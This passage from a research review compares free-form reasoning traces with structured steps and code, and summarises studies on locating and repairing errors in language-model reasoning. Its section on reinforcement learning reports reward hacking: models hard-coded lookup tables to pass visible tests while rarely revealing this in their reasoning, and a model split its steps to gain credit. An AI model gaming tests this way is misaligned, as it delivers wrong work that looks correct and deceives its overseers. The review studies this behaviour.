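- **Words without context.** Language models represent a word partly through its neighbours, so the representation of "car" in "red car" may include the color. `find[car]` might then look only for red cars, which leaves nothing for `filter[red]` to do. Subramanian and colleagues hid the other words from each module.
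- **Pretraining.** `find` and `filter` first practised on another set of pictures with labelled objects.

Even with all three changes, the score was only about half the maximum, and it varied greatly between objects. The improved `find` averaged 0.71 for dogs but 0.05 for safety pins, so a module's name can be misleading for some inputs even if it is accurate for others.

Subramanian and colleagues also tested programs that answer questions about a text. Here each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of a passage. If pᵢ is the probability that falls on the i-th correct phrase, the module's score is

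score = −Σ log pᵢ

Lower scores are better. A module that puts all its probability on a single correct phrase scores 0. If there are two correct phrases, it has to divide its probability between them, so its best possible score is about 1.4. Modules trained on final answers and example programs averaged 11.2. Also training some of the modules directly improved the average to 6.5 without lowering the quality of the answers.

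The same direct training helped the network answer new kinds of questions. After learning from questions about maximums, it scored 78.3 on questions about minimums, compared with 32.3 without the direct training. In the picture task, however, making the modules more faithful to their named jobs did not improve generalization.

Newer systems such as VisProg call vision models that developers trained separately, which should make it harder for one module to take over another's job, but the modules can still make ordinary mistakes. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) reports that in 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. In 2022, Gupta and Kembhavi had found that wrong programs were the leading problem on one of these datasets, so the models that write the programs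 may have improved since.

One question in the newer study was whether a picture contained a plastic laptop or chair. The program correctly located both objects and used a vision model to check whether each was plastic. The model wrongly returned "no" for the laptop, with a probability of 0.69, so the final answer was wrong too. The program's record shows this "no", but a reader has to check the picture to know it is wrong.

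### Free-form thinking before the code

Reasoning models usually write free-form reasoning before they write a program. In an example from *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a correct 12-line solution. It used 1,496 of them to choose a method, 1,541 to draft code and 2,923 to revise it. The complete function was already in the trace 211 tokens before the end.

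Someone can audit the 12 lines of code without reading the model's free-form text, and for many purposes that is enough. But the code shows only which method the model chose, not why. If a program deletes the user's original files, for instance, its code can't show whether the model misread the request or thought that tidying up would be helpful. Any explanation the model wrote is in the free-form text.

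The code may not even have produced the answer. Hwang and colleagues point out that models often solve a problem in prose and then run code only to confirm the result. They found that the final answer appeared in the output of at least one code block in 99.2% of solutions from THINC, 88.4% from a system called ReTool and 74.3% from another called rStar2. A match is weak evidence that the code produced the answer, because code that merely confirms an answer will usually print it too.

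Zhang and colleagues compared reasoning and code more directly, using 1,023 responses to programming tasks from DeepSeek-R1, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. People judged whether the reasoning was sound, and tests showed whether the code worked.

| | Code passed | Code failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 185 | 56 |
| Flawed reasoning | 25 | 757 |

By these counts, 11.9% of the working programs came after flawed reasoning, and 23% of the sound reasoning led to code that failed. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 18.5%, which doesn't match its table.) Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models not following their own steps when they wrote the code.

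The table suggests that the code usually reflects the reasoning, but the judgements of the reasoning were not independent of the test results. The people who judged the reasoning behind failed code could see the error messages and a reference solution. On one of the two task sets, their verdicts on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning agreed with the test results in all 230 cases, which would be surprising if they had judged the reasoning on its own. An unclear request can also cause errors in both the reasoning and the code, even if the model ignores its reasoning when it writes the code.

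Reinforcement learning can train a model to write programs that pass the tests but are still wrong. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained small Gemma 3 models to repair faulty programs and rewarded them for passing a set of tests they could see. The models often learned to write a lookup table instead of fixing the program. For example, if a program should add two numbers and one visible test adds 2 and 3, a lookup table just returns 5 for those inputs. The 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests, but its accuracy on hidden tests levelled off at about 32%.

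The model's reasoning almost never contained the lookup table, although the researchers searched it for lookup code and so would have missed a plan stated only in words. Here the program was easier to audit than the reasoning, because anyone who opened the code could see the table.

Jia, Benton and Easley also tried four changes to the training updates that left the reward the same. Three made the model much more likely to write the lookup code in its reasoning first. The most stable of these let only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the parameter updates. The model still wrote lookup tables, but they now appeared in its reasoning as well as its code.

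## Free and structured reasoning compared, and what locating an error allows

Most studies comparing prose and code have measured how often the final answer is right. Researchers could test more directly whether structure helps people or models find errors by showing them the same solution with and without marked steps and asking for the first mistake in each version.

### The same reasoning with and without numbered steps

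Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, ran this test on eight open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. In Thought-ICS, their method, the model writes one paragraph at a time, each limited to a single observation, calculation or deduction. If the final answer doesn't match the answer key, the model is told so and must give the number of the first faulty paragraph. A program deletes that paragraph and everything after it, and the model continues from what is left. This cycle can repeat up to ten times. In the comparison condition, the program joins the same paragraphs into one block of text, and the model must quote the exact words where the error begins.

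One problem asked for the distance between two parallel lines in space. Qwen2.5-32B correctly found a vector connecting the lines. Its plan in step 3 was to measure how far that vector extends in a direction perpendicular to the lines, but in three dimensions there are many such directions, and the model picked an arbitrary one. After feedback that its answer was wrong, it identified step 4 as the error, so it kept the bad plan from step 3, picked another direction and got another wrong answer. On its second attempt to locate the error, it identified step 3, switched to the formula for the distance from a point to a line, and got the right answer, 7.

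Three Claude models voted on the location of each error. If at least two chose the same step, that step became the reference location, and otherwise the researchers used the median of the models' three choices. All three agreed 68% of the time. The scores therefore measure agreement with Claude, and the models may make the same mistakes.

The text left after the cut was free of errors in an average of 65.5% of attempts with numbered steps (36–90% depending on the model) and 47.5% of attempts with joined text (17–67%). Most of this difference comes from the difficulty of quoting. In the joined condition, the program had to find the quoted words in the text, and it could not use 26.9% of the replies, compared with 0.8% of the replies that gave a number. Without the unusable replies, the two rates are about 66% and 65%.

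Models with at least 14 billion parameters benefited a little beyond this. Among usable replies, they named a step after the true first error 25% of the time with numbers and 30% with quotes. The smaller models showed no clear benefit. Numbering the paragraphs of an ordinary trace might therefore bring much of the same improvement, if the paragraphs correspond to sensible steps.

The experiment provides little evidence about long free-form traces. Only the two gpt-oss models are reinforcement-learned reasoning models, and Samanta and colleagues left these models' long-reasoning section empty so that all the working would appear in the visible response. A typical solution had only five to ten steps, depending on the model. The joined text was also not really free-form, because the model wrote it under an instruction to do one thing per paragraph.

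Continuing from an error-free beginning led to a right answer 2.7 times as often, on average, as continuing from one that still contained the error. An error left in place probably does mislead the model, as in the problem about parallel lines. But the model chose where each cut fell, so the two groups may differ in other ways. On a problem it handles well, a model is more likely both to find its mistake and to succeed on the next attempt. The model also doesn't have to locate the error exactly to get an error-free beginning, since it would always get one by naming step 1.

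With the answer key, Thought-ICS raised accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points. Much of that could come from repeated attempts, because the loop stops as soon as the answer is right. Ten random guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 94% of the time. Samanta and colleagues did not, for comparison, give models the same number of fresh starts under the same stopping rule. The joined condition also had fewer real attempts, because each unusable quote used up an attempt.

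A closer comparison comes from a version without the answer key, in which the model checks its own answer and uses the text of that check to guide both the search for the error and the new attempt. This raised gpt-oss-120B's accuracy by 22.2 points. Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticizes its solution and rewrites the whole thing, raised it by about 20 points, and the difference could be due to chance. So for the reasoning models, restarting from a particular step added little to criticizing and rewriting the whole solution. gpt-oss-120B wrote about 10,200 tokens per problem while checking and only about 300 while correcting, so it may have worked out the right answer during the check. For Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, Self-Refine hardly helped, and the new method did better by 3.7 points.

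### Checking each step against its stated premises

Numbered steps make an error easier to point to. Links between the steps can also reduce how much a checker has to read. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Their method has four stages:

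1. A language model lists the premises of each step.
2. It checks the step's mathematics without seeing the rest of the solution.
3. It checks whether the step follows from its premises, again without the other steps.
4. A program follows the links and marks a sound step as an inherited error if any of its premises is wrong.

In the pens trace, step 4 divides 96 by 9, and its premise is step 3, which put all 96 pens in bags. Step 4 passes its own check, but the program marks it as an inherited error because step 3 is wrong. Step 3 is harder to check, because the checker can recognize a wrong plan only by comparing it with the question, which the models in this study had.

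The table shows the results for grade-school solutions with wrong answers. Each figure is the share of steps of that type that the checker labelled correctly. With full context, the checker read the whole solution up to each step and chose that step's label directly.

| Type of step | Llama 3.1 70B, full context | Llama 3.1 70B, premises | GPT-4o, full context | GPT-4o, premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
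| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| New error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Inherited error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The gain was by far the biggest on inherited errors, partly because the premise method applied a fixed rule to them once it had found the original mistake, whereas with full context the model had to recognize them by itself. The gain on new errors is better evidence that narrower context helps, although the premise method also used separate questions about mathematics and logic, which could have helped too. The premise method produced more false alarms on correct steps, especially for Llama.

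The larger models found more than 88% of the premises on every test, and supplying the reference premises instead made little difference to most results. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples and disagreed with 4 of the premise labels and 5 of the error labels.

Mukherjee and colleagues also found that natural mistakes were harder to catch than planted ones. With full context, GPT-4o correctly labelled 75.3% of steps in grade-school solutions with planted errors and 53.8% in those with natural ones. Tests with planted errors, including several of those with human readers, may therefore make errors look easier to find than they are.

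*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to mathematical proofs. Many proofs are too hard to translate into Lean, so a language model rewrites them as modules in ordinary mathematical English. Each module states its premises and conclusion, argues from one to the other, and names the earlier results it uses, with no circular dependencies allowed. The model then checks each module separately, taking the conclusions of the others as given. A final model call turns the objections into a list of errors in the original proof and can drop trivial ones such as typos.

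One solution to a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad showed that a set S could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma used this as if it meant that all nonzero members of S had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The rewritten proof put the earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the checker flagged the error.

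The main baseline was a model that read the original proof in one pass. Both methods were run several times, and an error counted as flagged if any run flagged it, so extra runs caught more errors but also raised more false alarms. The modules gave higher recall at each level of precision.

- **Competition proofs.** On the Hard2Verify solutions, both methods caught about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini. The modules led to 28% fewer false flags per proof.
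- **Research papers.** Among 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, the modules caught more of the known errors and raised fewer unmatched flags. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors.
- **AI proofs of research problems.** Expert referees had found 24 errors in 16 proofs. With GPT-5.5, one run with modules caught 66% of them and one run of the ordinary method caught 54%, at nearly the same precision (77% and 76%). The gap in recall amounts to about three errors.

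Some of the benefit came from the rewriting itself. On the competition proofs, a model that graded the rewritten version in a single call also did better than one that graded the original. Checking each original step without rewriting did worse than the full method. The comparison favours the modules in one way, because both methods get the same number of runs but a run with modules makes many more model calls than a run without them.

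The translation is the weak point, as it was for VeryTrace, because it may hide a gap in the original proof by filling it. Barkallah and colleagues have the model compare the two versions and patch any differences, but a model that overlooked a gap while translating may overlook it again. The proofs were also finished, whereas in a raw reasoning trace the translator would first have to decide which lines the model had abandoned.

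### Repairing an error whose location is known

In the problem about parallel lines, naming the right step allowed the model to recover. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested how often a model recovers when the error's location comes from outside the model. In the traces it used, PaLM 2, an earlier Google model, sorted words, tracked objects as people swapped them, solved logic puzzles, did arithmetic or completed sequences of brackets. The mistakes were unambiguous, and on the four tasks that people labelled, agreement (alpha) was at least 0.979. GPT-4, the best model at finding the mistakes, identified the right location only 52.9% of the time.

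In the repair test, PaLM 2 was given the text before the labelled mistake and wrote up to eight replacements for the mistaken step, stopping at the first that differed from the original. It then completed the trace. The control repeated this procedure at randomly chosen steps.

| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers lost, true location | Right answers lost, random location |
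|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logic puzzles | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Retrying from the true location of the error repaired between 1.7 and 3.5 times as many wrong answers as retrying from a random step. Most of the wrong answers stayed wrong even with the true location, so "can correct them" somewhat overstates the result. Retrying from random steps also repaired a fair number, and without that control all the repairs would have seemed to come from knowing the location.

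Finding a mistake in a trace is also a poor reason to discard a correct answer. Some of the traces contained a mistake but still ended correctly, and restarting these sometimes made the answer wrong. Tyen and colleagues point out that the overall effect depends on the model's initial accuracy. For tracking objects, the rates in the table would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

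### When a retry is worth the risk

Hegde turns this trade-off into a simple rule. Suppose a detector flags N answers, of which a share p are truly wrong, and the model replaces every flagged answer with a new attempt. Let R be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that the retry makes right. Let D be the damage rate, the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The retries gain N × p × R answers and lose N × (1 − p) × D, so

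net gain = N × (pR − (1 − p)D)

This is positive only if pR is greater than D − pD. Moving the terms with p to one side gives

p > D / (R + D)

The threshold depends entirely on what the retry does. For tracking objects, R was 43.9% and D was 6.7%, so p needs to exceed only about 13%. Hegde's own experiment with LLaMA-2-7B-chat was much less favourable. The detector flagged 540 of 1,319 answers:

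| Flagged answers | Number | Changed by the retry | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 473 | 58 repaired | R = 12.3% |
| Right | 67 | 50 damaged | D = 74.6% |

At these rates, the threshold is 85.9%. The detector's precision was just above it, at 87.6%, and the retries gained 8 answers overall, which could easily be chance. A perfect detector that also raised 540 flags would have gained about 540 × 0.123 = 66 answers, or five percentage points. Doubling the repair rate with the existing detector would have gained about as many.

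The estimate for a perfect detector assumes that the wrong answers it would newly flag are as repairable as those already flagged. Hegde acknowledges this assumption, but the newly flagged answers could be more or less repairable.

Hegde concludes that repair is the real obstacle. That seems right for this model, but the model was unreliable. Even when it retried flagged problems that it had just solved, it got the right answer only a quarter of the time. A stronger model would probably repair more wrong answers and damage fewer right ones, which would lower the threshold. A system can also keep the old answer unless it has some reason to prefer the new one. When the test that turns a trace into a program was used to help choose between the two, the gain rose to 15 answers, which was still not statistically significant.

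The same arithmetic applies to Thought-ICS when models check their own answers. In one version, it corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong responses and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. Since these rates cover all responses, including those the model left alone, the method raises accuracy only if more than about 27% of the initial answers are wrong. For a model that is already right 90% of the time, rates like these would lower accuracy.

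Hegde also argues that about 84% of the wrong traces have no correct beginning worth keeping, because only the other 16% had a false equation somewhere after the first step. This is probably too pessimistic, because a trace can contain several useful steps before a wrong plan that involves no false equation. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a process reward model to find the first error in 3,000 wrong solutions by newer models. By this measure, 88% had at least one correct step before the error, and on average the correct part made up 34% of the steps.

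### What a successful retry shows

A successful retry does not prove that the named step caused the failure, because the retry is also a fresh sample. With the invented values for the pens trace, a restart just before step 4, which only inherits the mistake, would still reach the right answer 40% of the time. A critic that wrongly named step 4 could therefore look right after a single success. A restart before step 3, where the model forgot the broken pens, would succeed 92% of the time, but this is only slightly higher than the 90% success rate from starting the whole problem again.

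Three controls help to separate these possibilities:

- **A fresh start.** The model gets the same number of complete attempts, with the same rule for when to stop. This measures how much comes from trying again.
- **A restart from another step.** A random step tests whether any restart would do. A step at a similar position is better, because an earlier cut lets the model rewrite more of the trace.
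- **A restart just after the named step.** This keeps the step in place and resamples only what follows. In the pens trace, success falls from 92% before step 3 to 40% after it, which is strong evidence that step 3 matters.

Comparing restarts from before and after a step measures the step's advantage, so, like other measures of advantage, it misses errors the model makes habitually. Replacing the step with a corrected version can reveal the effect of such an error, but the investigator has to know the correction.

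Testing whether criticism helps the model also requires a control. In Hegde's study, a retry guided by a diagnosis of how the first attempt had failed repaired 18.5% of wrong answers on the training problems. A retry without the diagnosis repaired 15.1%, so most of the repairs would probably have happened anyway.

The evidence that restarting from correct steps helps a model solve hard problems lacks a control for the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems and kept the correct beginnings of the failed ones. On 8 problems where all 32 attempts had failed, at least one of these beginnings led to a right answer. But the model wrote 32 continuations from each beginning, which could mean up to 1,024 extra attempts at a problem. It might have solved some of the 8 with that many new attempts from scratch.

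### Training from the first located error

A located error can also improve the training signal, since an ordinary final-answer reward treats every token in a failed trace alike. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), from the same team as Thought-ICS, tests this with a method called SRPO. The model names the first wrong step in one of its failed traces, then writes four new continuations from just before that step, as well as four complete attempts at the problem. Training compares the four continuations with each other and rewards or penalizes only the text after the restart, not the beginning they share.

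In theory, locating errors accurately could greatly reduce sampling. Suppose only a share q of the points in a model's traces offer a much better next step. Samanta and colleagues prove that, in an idealized version of the method, restarting only from these points cuts the samples needed for their guarantee by a factor of 1/q², or 100 if q is 10%. The proof assumes a perfect way of recognizing these points.

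One version of the experiment restarted from random steps to test whether the location itself helps. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-14B after training on olympiad problems, averaged over three runs.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | Random restart | Located restart (SRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Multi-step factual questions | 71.4% | 69.5% | 69.6% | 74.9% |
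| Common-sense questions | 65.8% | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Physics questions | 26.6% | 26.9% | 39.8% | 45.5% |

SRPO had the best score on seven of the ten tests for Qwen and on six for OLMo-3-7B. But none of the methods improved Qwen on olympiad mathematics, the kind of problem it had trained on. In common-sense reasoning and physics, restarting at random points produced most of SRPO's gain over GRPO, so restarting accounts for more of the gain than locating the error does. The physics scores also varied by about 12 points between runs, so the difference between the two kinds of restart is uncertain.

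The coding experiment is better evidence that locating the error helps. SRPO reached a given success rate two to three times as fast as either GRPO or random restarts, which performed about equally well. Claude Opus 4.5 judged that about half of the steps the model chose came after the real error. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of cases when the beginning was error-free and in 16.3% when it wasn't, though differences in difficulty could again explain some of that gap.

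Liu and colleagues' method, VPPO, uses the error's location without restarting. A process reward model finds the first wrong step in each failed trace. Tokens before that step earn 0.5, and tokens from that step on earn 0. Every token in a trace with a right answer earns 1. Training then subtracts the group's average from these rewards.

Among the four traces about 15% of 80, trace C was correct until it wrote "12 + 6 = 19". If all its steps are the same length, the method gives each correct step a value of about −0.09 and the wrong step −0.59, whereas GRPO gave every step −1. For more capable models, Liu and colleagues set any negative values for the correct steps to zero. With this method, a model can also learn from a group in which every attempt failed, which GRPO does not allow.

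The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests. Two of the alternatives also use judgements of individual steps, but combine these into one reward for the whole trace.

| Model | GRPO | Average step score added to the reward | Reward for the share of steps before the first error | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
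| Qwen3-4B, thinking off | 42.9% | 39.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% |

VPPO gains a modest 1.4 to 1.9 points over GRPO. The two alternatives mostly did worse than GRPO, which suggests that it matters where in the trace the reward goes. None of these baselines gives partial credit up to a random step, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain depends on locating the error correctly.

An early version also rewarded the wrong behaviour. The model had to number its steps, and it learned to split its reasoning into many tiny ones because this put more text before the first error, where it earned credit. Liu and colleagues reduced this splitting by withholding credit from the last part of the correct text.

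Both training methods look for errors only in traces with wrong answers, so trace B, whose two mistakes cancel out, would still earn full reward under VPPO, and SRPO would never choose it for a restart.
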